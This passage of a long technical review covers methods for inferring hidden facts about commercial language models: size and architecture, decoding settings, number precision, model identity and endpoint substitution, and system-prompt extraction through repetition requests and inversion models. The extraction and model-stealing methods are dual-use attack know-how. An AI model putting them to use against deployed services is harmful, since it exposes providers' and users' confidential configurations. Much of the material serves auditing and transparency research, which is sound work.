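where ℓ is the number of tokens in the prompt, α is a fixed delay and β reflects the speed of the hardware and software. They send prompts of different lengths, request a single token in reply and measure how quickly the delay grows. Models of known width and depth supply β. The width estimate supplies d, which leaves L as the only unknown.

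Timing measures the product of depth and width, so an error in one produces an error in the other. If the first stage estimated Llama 3.1 8B's width as 3,072, the timing stage would estimate 43 layers instead of 32, and the size formula would give about 6 billion parameters instead of 8 billion.

The estimate also depends on β, which the researchers could calibrate because they ran every model themselves, on a single GPU and one request at a time. When they calibrated on one type of Nvidia GPU and tested on another, the average error stayed at about 50%. But that correction requires timing other models on the target's hardware. A commercial service may also process many customers' requests together and split a model across several GPUs, and the experiments tested neither.

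Unusual designs cause further errors. Qwen 3.5 models needed a separate calibration because many of their layers use a form of attention whose computation grows in proportion to the prompt's length rather than to its square. Two Granite models accept only 4,096 tokens of input, too few for the quadratic term to dominate. An outsider could discover a short input limit but might not know which kind of attention a closed model uses.

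### How accurate NightVision is, and what it costs

The paper reports several averages for different sets of models, and they are easy to confuse.

| Models covered | Width used for depth and size | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 test models | Not applicable | Width 23% |
| MoE models among them | Not applicable | Width 9% |
| Models of at least 3 billion parameters | True width | Depth and total parameters about 53% |
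| Larger models, from 4 billion (dense) to 30 billion (MoE), at about 800 billion tokens | Estimated width | Width 40%, depth 25%, total parameters 65% |

The 23% figure includes twelve results within 10% of the true width and errors of 49% to 64% on the hardest dense models. The last row is closest to an outsider's position, since an outsider would not know the true width. Depth estimates are better there than in the row above, but the two rows cover different models, so this does not mean that a wrong width helps. Below 3 billion parameters, errors in depth and size often exceeded 100%.

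Ellis and colleagues suggest that MoE models do well because routing each token through a few experts makes the width easier to detect. A simpler explanation may be that none of the MoE models they tested is wider than 2,048, and narrow models need fewer shared tokens. The test therefore gives little reason to expect 9% on a wide commercial MoE model.

The researchers also estimated parameter counts using information that an outsider would lack. They took the proportions of each model's layers from its published design where they could, and otherwise used Llama's. They did not test any production models.

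The main obstacle is cost. NightVision needs between 10¹¹ and 10¹² tokens per target, with a median of about 4 × 10¹¹. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, that is $100,000 to $1 million, with a median of about $400,000. Carlini and colleagues spent at most $800 to find the width of an OpenAI model. In the 23 cases where NightVision came within 30% of the true width, it used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as their method would have needed. Caching discounts could lower the cost, because about three quarters of the tokens are a short system prompt repeated with every request.

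Time is also a limit, since the largest budget means 20 billion requests for one model, which would take almost eight months at 1,000 requests a second. The width stage cannot be used on models that return no logprobs, which now include OpenAI's strongest, whatever the budget.

Timing is far cheaper. Ellis and colleagues budgeted only 10 million tokens for it, or $10 at the same assumed price, and found that more data barely improved the results. But without a separate estimate of the width, timing gives only the product of width and depth.

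### Size from obscure facts

A different approach needs only the model's text output. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall. The year a small museum opened, for example, can't be deduced, so the model must have stored it. Even if the possible answers are narrowed to a span of about 500 years, storing the exact year takes about 9 bits. Earlier experiments found that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that stores more such facts must have more parameters.

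Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest asks for the capital of Norway, and the hardest include the country of a little-known hill. Another AI model grades the answers, and the score A is the average share of correct answers across the tiers. Li first posted the paper in April 2026 and later revised it. In the revised version, the line fitted to 93 open models is

A = 0.242 + 0.159 log₁₀ N

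where N is the total parameter count in billions. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives about 4.7 trillion parameters. Because the scale is logarithmic, each additional percentage point raises the estimate by about 16%, and ten points more than quadruple it. Small changes in how people ask or grade the questions can therefore have large effects.

Li removed each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.48, and 72% were within a factor of two. Li also published estimates for 97 proprietary models. The 90% interval extends by a factor of 3.2 above and below each estimate, so for GPT-5.5 it runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. Li acknowledges that this interval is wider than the uncertainty of estimates based on price and speed.

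The method could also measure an MoE model's total parameter count, which NightVision's size formula misses. Among 41 open MoE configurations, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explained 41%. Li concludes that facts are spread across all the experts, including those that a given token does not use.

The most detailed published criticism is *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, in which Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) argue that such a comparison exaggerates the difference. In the first version of Li's data, where the figures were 79% for total parameters and 51% for active parameters, most active counts lay between 10 and 40 billion, which left little variation for a fitted line to explain. When Li used each count to predict the sizes of held-out models, the typical errors were much closer, at factors of 1.49 for total parameters and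 1.69 for active parameters.

### What happened to the 9.7 trillion figure

The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, a number that circulated widely on Twitter. Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis and found two serious problems. Li subtracted points for wrong answers, and the code then raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper said it did not. This raised the scores of small models, which guess more often, and flattened the line Li used to infer large models' sizes. They also flagged 131 questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong, many because several people or places shared a name.

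Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. The corrected line also fitted the open models less well, explaining 81.5% of the variation instead of 91.7%. A commenter asked why removing the floor was more correct if it made the predictions worse. Sturb and LawrenceC took the change in the estimate as evidence that the method depends too heavily on arbitrary choices, and did not present 1.5 trillion as the true size.

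Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper in about four days without outside review, and agreed that "no single point estimate is honest". The revised version removes the penalty, drops 89 faulty questions and reports ranges. It doesn't show that the scoring rule it adopts is the right one. In Li's own comparison, three rules fit the open models almost equally well but give GPT-5.5 sizes of 3.0, 4.1 and 4.7 trillion parameters.

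Penalizing wrong answers also changes the estimates for some companies' models more than others. Without a penalty, GPT-4.1, which usually guesses instead of declining to answer, is estimated at 2.2 trillion parameters, and Claude Opus 4.7, which often declines, at 538 billion. With one point off for each wrong answer, both are estimated at 1.2 trillion.

### Whether training distorts the estimate

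Any estimate based on knowledge assumes that models of the same size learn and report roughly the same number of facts. Li's study of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 supports this assumption, as it found no significant improvement in scores over time after controlling for size. Sturb and LawrenceC obtained the same result from the earlier data, even after controlling for developer and model family. On average, better training methods have therefore not made newer models look much larger than they are.

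Individual models can deviate much further. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, but its score implies 1.5 trillion. The larger V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, but its score implies 181 billion when it answers without reasoning first and 2.2 trillion when it reasons. Hermes 3, a further-trained version of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama, appears to have 22 billion.

Refusals are a common cause of underestimates. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. Their overall scores were 51.1% and 72.6%, which correspond on Li's line to about 49 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. Li attributes most of that gap to refusals and treats the results for heavily safety-trained models as lower bounds.

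These cases also cast doubt on the 3.2-fold interval. Li excluded some open models from the calibration because they refused excessively or had been degraded by further training. The interval therefore describes models that behave normally, and an outsider cannot be sure whether a closed model is one of them.

### Lower bounds from famous texts

In a May 2026 paper, Nikolić uses memorised passages instead of facts. He gives each model fragments of 37 famous texts, including *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution, and asks for the next word. Larger models usually get more of these words right. Testing a model takes 123,000 prompts, or a few million tokens, which would cost a few dollars at the price assumed above.

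Nikolić combines the results into a single score and fits a curve to 19 dense open models. When each model was held out in turn, every size estimate fell within a factor of two of the true size, so Nikolić takes half the estimate as a lower bound. Nikolić also tests whether the target predicts the texts significantly better than a dense model of known size. If it does, Nikolić infers that the target is at least as large. The final bound is the higher of the two bounds.

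On 16 open MoE models, the bound never exceeded the true total parameter count, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of it. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has a trillion parameters, but its bound was only 111 billion. The bound held for all 16 models, which is encouraging but also compatible with a failure rate as high as 17%.

The bounds assume that famous texts appear about equally often in every developer's training data and that size matters more than other differences in training. Nikolić tested the first assumption by checking whether the same texts are easier to predict for different models. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.91 for the famous texts and 0.43 for four obscure ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

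This shows that the same books are easy for every model, but not that every model saw them equally often. If one developer repeated all 37 texts twice as often as another, the ranking could stay the same while accuracy rose, and the bound could then be too high. Distortions in the other direction are less harmful, since a model trained not to recite books would only get a weaker bound.

### Where the estimates overlap

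Li's estimates cover many of the 21 closed models that Nikolić tested. In the table, the results for GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4 come from applying Li's fitted line and interval to the published scores. Li's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is for the model with reasoning on, whereas Nikolić tested every model with reasoning off.

| Closed model | Nikolić's lower bound | Li's revised estimate (90% interval) |
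|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.6 trillion (503 billion to 5.1 trillion) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion | 766 billion (240 billion to 2.5 trillion) |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion (334 billion to 3.4 trillion) |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion (677 billion to 6.9 trillion) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 billion | 500 billion (160 billion to 1.6 trillion) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 billion | 245 billion (77 to 785 billion) |
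| Claude Sonnet 4 | 405 billion | 49 billion (15 to 157 billion) |

The first six rows are compatible, because a lower bound can be far below the true size. In the last row, Nikolić's minimum is more than twice the upper end of Li's interval. Refusals probably explain the conflict, since Sonnet 4 declined so many of Li's questions. If so, Li's result is only another lower bound, and its interval is of little use for estimating the model's size.

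Both later estimates of GPT-3.5 Turbo's size also provide a check on Finlayson and colleagues' inference that it used about 7 billion parameters per token. They are estimates of total parameters, so they could fit that figure if the model were an MoE, but they could equally mean that the guess about its width was wrong. Neither Li nor Nikolić reports confirmation from a provider for any of these models, and NightVision can't settle the question because it wasn't tested on closed models.

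The two methods also rank companies differently. Nikolić's bounds are higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for GPT-4.1, while Li estimates that GPT-4.1 is considerably larger. The bounds are too loose to support Nikolić's suggestion that OpenAI may have stopped increasing the size of its models, which is based partly on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all receiving the same bound of 111 billion parameters. If the bounds underestimate these models by as much as they did the open MoE models, each could have anywhere from about 130 billion to a trillion parameters.

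## Decoding settings, numerical precision and model identity

Decoding settings, unlike width and size, belong to the service around the model, and a provider or app developer can change them without retraining. They leave traces in ordinary text because they affect how often each token appears when someone sends the same prompt many times.

### What each setting does to the probabilities

Suppose a model gives four possible next tokens, A to D, the probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Dividing the logits by a temperature T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

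p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Top-k and nucleus sampling both keep a set K of likely tokens and discard the rest:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ / (sum of pⱼ over K) for tokens in K, and 0 for all others

K has a fixed size k in top-k sampling, while in nucleus sampling it grows until its total probability reaches the threshold.

| Token | Original | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
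| A | 0.50 | 0.685 | 0.625 | 0.526 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.247 | 0.375 | 0.316 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.062 | 0 | 0.158 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |
| A divided by B | 1.67 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Temperature changes the ratio between A and B, but all four tokens can still appear. Top-k and nucleus sampling make some tokens impossible without changing that ratio. A second prompt that made all four tokens equally likely would distinguish top-k from nucleus sampling, because top-k would still allow only two tokens, while nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 would need all four. A temperature of zero can't be used in the formula, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that software usually treats it as an instruction to always pick the most likely token.

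Anyone who knows the original probabilities of two tokens can work out the temperature from how often each one appears:

T = ln(p_A / p_B) / ln(p′_A / p′_B)

In the example this is 0.511 / 1.022, or 0.5. The formula still works if the system discards tokens afterwards, because rescaling the remaining probabilities does not change their ratio.

### Two studies from 2023

Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023) proved this result in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* and based a full procedure on it. They regarded decoding settings as a trade secret of companies that build products on someone else's model. They estimated that paying people to compare nine configurations could cost $63,000.

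One method estimated a temperature from about 10,000 queries and a nucleus threshold from 5,000. On GPT-3, it returned 0.795 for a true temperature of 0.8, and 0.903 for a true threshold of 0.9. It also identified the combination of decoding methods in all 100 randomly chosen test setups.

These results assume the attacker already knows the model's own probabilities for at least the top two tokens. That was reasonable in 2023, when the GPT-3 API returned them. Naseh and colleagues also tested only decoding setups they had configured themselves around GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo.

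The paper's costs of $0.80, $1, $4 and $40 for four versions of GPT-3 are calculated from 400,000 queries of five tokens each at each version's price. They are for a worst case in which the target combines top-k with nucleus sampling, although the GPT-3 API did not offer top-k.

The nucleus estimate can also differ from the actual threshold. Dividing a token's original probability by its final one gives the total original probability of the tokens that were kept, which in the example is 0.50 / 0.526, or 0.95. The actual threshold was 0.9, but any value above 0.80 and up to 0.95 would have kept the same three tokens.

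Naseh and colleagues suggested a defence in which providers randomly replace about one token in ten with another likely one. In all six of their tests, this made the temperature estimate too high, by 0.09 to 0.17. A temperature of 0.9, for example, was estimated as 1.07. The text became only slightly less predictable, but they measured this on stories, and a random replacement in a line of code or a date would do more damage.

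*Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes how to infer decoding settings from tokens that never appear in the output. The method uses prompts that should have many equally likely continuations and counts how many different ones appear. When the researchers repeatedly asked ChatGPT to report the roll of a twenty-sided die, only 14 of the 20 numbers came up. They also tested the method on four open models using top-k sampling, which chooses each token from the k most likely. With k set at random between 1 and 500, the estimate was within five of the true value 71% to 81% of the time.

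Estimating a nucleus threshold also requires a reference model with similar probabilities. For ChatGPT, the researchers used versions of GPT-3. Four prompts gave estimates of 0.84, 0.74, 0.79 and 0.86, with an average of 0.81, which they had no way to validate.

The estimated threshold depends heavily on the choice of reference. If ChatGPT had assigned equal probability to all twenty numbers, 14 remaining after truncation would imply a threshold between 0.65 and 0.70, whereas the researchers estimated 0.79 from a die prompt. A strong learned preference for certain numbers could also leave others missing from the outputs without any truncation.

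No published study appears to have repeated either experiment on a current closed model. Doing so would be harder now because OpenAI does not provide logprobs or let developers set the temperature for its strongest models. Recent work estimates temperature from text alone, using an open model's probabilities. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, found that this works when the open model wrote the text, and often when a closely related model did. It fails at low temperatures, where different settings produce identical text, and for some pairs of models the estimate was almost unrelated to the true value.

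*API-TAIL* (2026) comes closest to a test on real services. To allow for undocumented settings, it fits a temperature to text from 26 commercial endpoints serving two current open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The researchers did not try to list those settings, but in earlier work they had found one on a model developer's own endpoint, a penalty of about 1.5 on tokens that had already appeared.

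### What 20 logprobs reveal about number formats

Computers store numbers in formats that trade precision for speed and memory. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. Just above 1, neighbouring values are about 0.0000001 apart in FP32 and about 0.008 apart in BF16. The gaps double at each power of two, so in every format the values are closer together near zero and further apart at larger magnitudes.

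APIs usually return logprobs in FP32, whatever format the logits had. BF16 logits lie on a coarse grid, but converting them to logprobs subtracts the same constant, *w*, from each one, which moves them off the grid. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando et al., ICLR 2026) shows how to reverse this by searching for a value of *w* that, when added to every logprob, puts them all back on it.

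Their blog post, *precision extraction*, gives an example in which w is 3.137399. The last column below shows the results as fractions to make clear that they are whole numbers of grid steps.

| Token | Logprob returned | Logprob plus w | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New line | −1.012399 | 2.125 | 136/64 |
| I | −2.371774 | 0.765625 | 196/256 |
| You | −3.793649 | −0.65625 | −168/256 |
| It | −4.059275 | −0.921875 | −236/256 |

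A wrong w would leave some tokens' values between grid points. The grid's uneven spacing helps identify w, because on a perfectly regular grid the values would still fit after all being shifted by one step. The search is also short because BF16 has only 65,536 possible values. The first logprob therefore leaves at most that many candidates for w, and the other 19 eliminate the wrong ones. The program tries the coarsest formats first and reports FP32 if none of them fits.

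Zhang and colleagues ran this on 100 prompts for each of ten commercial models.

| Format found | Models | Agreement across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | 100% |
| BF16 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| BF16 | GPT-4.1 nano | 98% |
| BF16 | GPT-4o | 97% |

The BF16 results are more convincing because 20 finer-grained numbers would almost never all fall on a coarse grid by chance. The method commonly confuses two formats only when their precision is similar. On a small open model whose logits the researchers had rounded themselves, it mistook one version of FP8 for another 11% of the time.

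FP32, by contrast, is the test's default result. A non-standard format or any FP32 adjustment to the logits before softmax would also produce it. The apparent change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o might therefore reflect new software around the model. The test also does not show the format of the weights, and Zhang and colleagues could not verify any of the ten results.

*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) describes the leak as minor. A list of 20 logprobs, which reveals very little about a model's width, was enough for the test, but a small amount of random noise would defeat it. The paper adds that current frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer return logprobs. It also cites earlier work that used rounding differences to identify hardware.

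### Identifying a model from one-word answers

Recognising a model is easier than measuring it, because the tester only has to pick it out of a list. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) did this by asking for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound" and "Name a poet". Models agree on many of these, but each also has some characteristic answers. For example, one may keep answering "petrichor" when asked for a smell, while most others say "lavender".

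Parikh put 96 such questions to 94 models, eight times each, and recorded how often each model gave each answer. To identify an unknown model, the method gives every candidate a score, which is the sum over the unknown model's answers of

ln((n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V))

Here n is the number of times the candidate gave that answer, N is the number of times it answered the question, and V is one more than the number of different answers seen across all models. Suppose V is 20 and one candidate said "petrichor" in six of eight answers, while another never said it in eight. The estimated probability of "petrichor" is then 6.1/10 for the first and 0.1/10 for the second, so seeing it once favors the first by 61 to 1. Adding 0.1 prevents one unexpected answer from ruling out a model.

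The method identified the exact model 54.5% of the time from one answer to each of 10 random questions, 92.5% of the time with 40 questions, and 98.4% with all 96. Guessing would be right 1.1% of the time. The test answers came from the same collection runs as the profiles, which could have inflated these accuracies. But on a later day, the method identified 14 models 98% of the time from two answers to each of 31 questions, and in a blind test it recognised all ten models served by another host, DeepInfra.

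A system prompt makes the task harder. The sentence "You are a helpful assistant." lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and a prompt that named the model Ava lowered it by 9 to 16. Collecting more answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. With 31 questions asked four times each, accuracy was 94% under the first prompt and 91% under the second.

The method can also suggest where a model came from. The company Writer presents Palmyra X5 as its own work and has not said which model, if any, it was built on. Among the 94 models, Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B, an open model from Alibaba, were each other's nearest match. Shared ancestry would explain why the two answer alike, but the similarity does not prove it. Because the method always picks from its list, it would match an unlisted model to whichever listed one answers most similarly.

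### An audit of 96 endpoints

Parikh then tested OpenRouter, a marketplace where many companies serve the same open models. The audit covered 96 endpoints of 13 models and cost $7.20. The answers from 92 of the endpoints matched the advertised model better than any other model.

One of the four exceptions was a clear substitution. An endpoint advertised as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave answers closest to those of Google's Gemma 4, while Maverick ranked 91st in similarity among the 94 candidates. When asked its name, the endpoint answered "Gemma 4" in two of three samples. It also billed three test messages as 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, the same counts billed for Gemma 4 elsewhere, whereas Maverick's tokenizer gives 15, 40 and 21.

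The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts from its own records, and the endpoint disappeared from the site within a week of Parikh's report.

The other exceptions are less damning. An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 answered like the older Kimi K2, but so did other providers' K2.5 endpoints when Parikh turned their reasoning off, so the cause was probably a difference in settings. An endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 most resembled a later Mistral release in two of three runs. Mistral itself ran that endpoint, and may have been serving the newer model under the old name or adding text that changed the answers. A DeepSeek endpoint matched different wrong models on different days, and Parikh could not determine what it was running.

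### Billed tokens as evidence of added text

Providers charge for every input token the model processes, usually including any they add. A bill for more tokens than the user sent can therefore reveal a hidden prompt. Parikh sent the question "What is today's date?" with no system prompt and compared the charges.

| Model | Billed input tokens |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 90 to 93 |
| MiniMax M3 | 181 |
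| Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 | 211 |
| Palmyra X5 | 243 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1,247 |

Differences between tokenizers are too small to explain a hundredfold gap. Grok 4.7's surplus was the same for every message, and from the second call onwards the bill showed 1,152 tokens coming from a cache of previously processed text, so the same prefix must precede every request. The count gives the prefix's length, but recovering its wording takes other methods. All the requests went through OpenRouter, so the marketplace rather than the developer could have added the text.

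Billed tokens give only a lower limit on how much text a provider adds, so a normal bill does not rule out added text. GPT-5, three later GPT-5 models and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 all gave the correct date even though the question was billed as only 11 or 12 tokens, so the date reached them through something that was not billed.

Extra tokens alone are not evidence of substitution either. In the audit, 19 endpoints charged for more tokens than others serving the same model, and 15 of them still matched the advertised model. On the Kimi K2.5 endpoint, the surplus fell from 19 tokens to 1 when Parikh supplied a system prompt, which suggests that this prompt replaced a default one.

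### Tests that serve both attackers and customers

An attacker could use these tests to learn which model an app runs on and which known weaknesses to try. The app's customers can use them to check that they are getting the model they pay for, since a reseller can save money by secretly serving a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines a market of unofficial "shadow" APIs, where buyers have little other evidence of which model they are getting. For a closed model, the reference answers have to come from an endpoint the customer already trusts. *KBF* (2026) collected references this way and tested its method on 16 commercial endpoints.

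How much substitution an audit finds depends on how strictly it defines a match. According to Parikh, an earlier test found that 11 of 31 Llama endpoints produced a different distribution of answers from Meta's own weights. Parikh's figure of 92 matches out of 96 is consistent with this, because a compressed copy of Llama may answer differently from the original and still resemble Llama more than any other model. Strict tests can also reject honest endpoints that use hidden prompts. In one experiment Parikh cites, added text made two of these tests reject honest endpoints 67% and 53% of the time.

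Customers may also want to know whether an endpoint has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the letter "x" every hour, requests one token in reply, and records the top logprobs. Logprobs fluctuate slightly even when the endpoint has not changed, because the calculation depends on the hardware and on other customers' requests in the same batch. The method therefore averages each token's logprob over many requests and tests whether the averages before and after a given moment differ by more than chance would explain.

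This method could detect a single step of fine-tuning in altered copies of five small open models. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that rely on text, and it was also the most accurate of the three. LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the weights much less, was harder for all three to detect.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open models, whose users might expect the weights to stay the same. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints appeared to change. The test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. The researchers contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

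Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter returned logprobs. Providers that withhold logprobs to protect their models also take away the cheapest way for customers to notice a change. A provider can't easily block the uses it considers harmful while permitting this monitoring, because both rely on the same numbers.

Auditing costs more and detects less when only text is available. API-TAIL is designed for endpoints that send just some requests to a cheaper model. It measures how improbable each reply is under the advertised model, fits one temperature to the whole batch, and counts the replies whose improbability is still more than three standard deviations above what is expected. The fitted temperature absorbs most of the effect of an undocumented setting, which shifts all the replies together, while a substitute model produces individual outliers.

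With 200 requests, the method wrongly flagged endpoints that served the advertised model at most 6.9% of the time. When a different model answered one request in ten, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected the substitution in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous Qwen release on its developer's own platform. The method requires a copy of the advertised model's weights, so customers of closed models cannot use it.

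A dishonest provider can also prepare for an audit. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes fine-tuning a weak model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) finds that identity tests can mislead when the provider swaps models partway through a conversation. Parikh acknowledges that a provider could recognise the published questions and send them to the genuine model, and has not tested any countermeasure.

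A passed test is therefore weaker evidence than a failed one like the Maverick case, where the answers, the stated name and the bill all pointed to the same other model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that software checks alone are unreliable and proposes running models on secure hardware that can certify which model is loaded. Providers would have to agree to install this hardware.

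## System prompts

Billed token counts can show that there is hidden text, but not its wording or meaning. Most attempts to learn what hidden text says target the system prompt.

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analysed 407 system prompts from 62 companies, most of which outsiders had leaked or reconstructed. The prompts for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words. Across the whole collection, about 58% of the words dealt with tools and how to call them, 12% with formatting and style, and 5% with safety policy. These shares are rough because the program that sorted the passages got only 35 of 48 right in a check. Patsakis and colleagues conclude that a system prompt resembles a configuration file more than a statement of values.

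Even a few lines in a system prompt can matter a great deal to users. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,249 instructions from the prompts of 88 commercial products and found that about 40% of the products had at least one instruction that worked against users' interests. One forbids the model to say that it is an AI. Another requires it to work the user's personal information into its answers without explanation. Companies rarely disclose such instructions, so customers, journalists, competitors and attackers all have reasons to extract prompts.

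### What counts as recovering a prompt

Suppose the airline's system prompt includes the sentence "Offer a voucher before a refund, and never refund more than £200." One outsider might obtain that sentence word for word. Another might work out from repeated complaints to the chatbot that it offers vouchers first and has a refund limit. A third might learn from the bill only that the airline has added some text. A competitor copying the chatbot needs only the meaning of the prompt, while someone searching it for a password needs the exact text.

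Researchers measure recovery with several scores, usually out of 100. BLEU reflects how many short runs of words two texts share, and token F1 how many words they share in any order. Cosine similarity is meant to compare meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, a and b, and the score is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which equals 1 (or 100) when the two lists point in the same direction. Only an exact match shows that the wording is right.

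### Getting the model to repeat its instructions

A system prompt reaches the model as tokens in the same sequence as the user's message. Special markers may separate the two, and training may teach the model to give the system prompt priority, but nothing in the network stops it from copying the earlier tokens into its answer. Extraction by repetition means finding a request that gets the model to copy them.

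Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, measured how often prompt extraction works. They gave 11 models 853 known prompts from three collections and sent up to 105 different requests to extract each prompt, which cost less than $1 per prompt on GPT-4. They counted an exact match if their best guess contained every sentence of the prompt, and an approximate match if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order.

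Averaged over the three collections, the share of prompts extracted exactly ranged from 42.5% to 74.1% across the models, and the share extracted approximately ranged from 67.9% to 95.2%. For GPT-4, the shares were 63.3% and 86.0%. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Llama-2 chat models leaked prompts even though they all had markers separating the system prompt from the user's message.

None of these prompts told the model to keep them secret, and many were short. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran an older attack on 150 prompts, from simple ones of about 100 tokens to commercial ones of more than 4,000. The attack's scores fell as the prompts became longer and more structured, and also when the user could see only the final answer and not the model's reasoning and tool calls. The 2023 success rates therefore probably overstate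 how well the same requests would work against a current agent.

### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

A model asked for its system prompt may invent one, and an outsider has no original to compare it with. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito reasoned that a real prompt should stay the same across different requests, while invented ones should vary. They trained a classifier on 16,000 extractions for which they knew the true prompt. The classifier takes an extraction, together with the others from the same target, and estimates how much of the true prompt that extraction contains. When its confidence exceeded 90%, it was right over 90% of the time for five models and about 80% for Alpaca-7B. Every target in these tests had a hidden prompt, so the figures do not show how the classifier would perform on a model without one.

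A later check compared a system prompt extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with the one an Anthropic employee had posted publicly in early March 2024. The extracted version, dated 13 March, was very similar but lacked three sentences and had an additional one about links and videos. Extractions in several languages showed the same differences. The researchers thought Anthropic had probably changed the prompt in the meantime, which is plausible, but nobody outside the company could confirm it.

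### Reconstructing a prompt from its effects

A system prompt can also be inferred without getting the model to quote it. The prompt is useful only because it changes the model's output, and researchers can train a second model to infer the prompt from those changes, a method called inversion.

In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris, Zhao and colleagues tested how much the probabilities for a single next token reveal about earlier text. They replaced one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym. The change still affected the probabilities much later in the passage, mostly those of unlikely tokens.

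"Language Model Inversion" (Morris et al., 2023) collected about two million instructions, ran each through Llama-2 7B, and recorded the next-token probabilities for all 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. It then trained an inversion model with 222 million parameters to reconstruct each instruction from those probabilities. On held-out prompts of up to 64 tokens, the inversion model scored 59 on BLEU and 78 on token F1, and recovered 27% of the prompts exactly. On two other collections of prompts, exact recovery fell to between 6% and 11%.

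Inversion also recovered 23% of prompts exactly from the chat version of the model, which had been told not to reveal its prompt. None of the researchers' 20 direct requests produced an exact copy. But inversion needs the full list of probabilities, and obtaining it took hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt even before providers restricted logit bias and logprobs. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) presents a stronger version for cases where probabilities are available. It uses the low-dimensional structure of the output layer to compress each list without loss, which lets the inversion model read the probabilities from several successive tokens.

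*output2prompt* needs only a model's text outputs. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) trained it on 64 outputs per prompt, which took four hours on one GPU. For system prompts, the outputs are answers to four ordinary questions, such as what the app can do, which no filter could distinguish from a customer's questions.

| Target | Cosine similarity | BLEU | Token F1 | Exact match |
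|---|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts, Llama-2 Chat (used in training) | 96.7 | 56.8 | 79.5 | 21.1% |
| User prompts, GPT-3.5 | 93.0 | 33.4 | 61.5 | 9.0% |
| User prompts, Mistral 7B | 93.4 | 32.4 | 61.0 | 7.0% |
| User prompts, Gemma 2B | 92.4 | 31.0 | 57.7 | 6.1% |
| Synthetic system prompts, GPT-3.5 | 98.1 | 36.8 | 73.8 | Not reported |
| Real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store | 89.9 | 6.4 | 37.6 | Not reported |

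### Why a similarity above 92 is not the text

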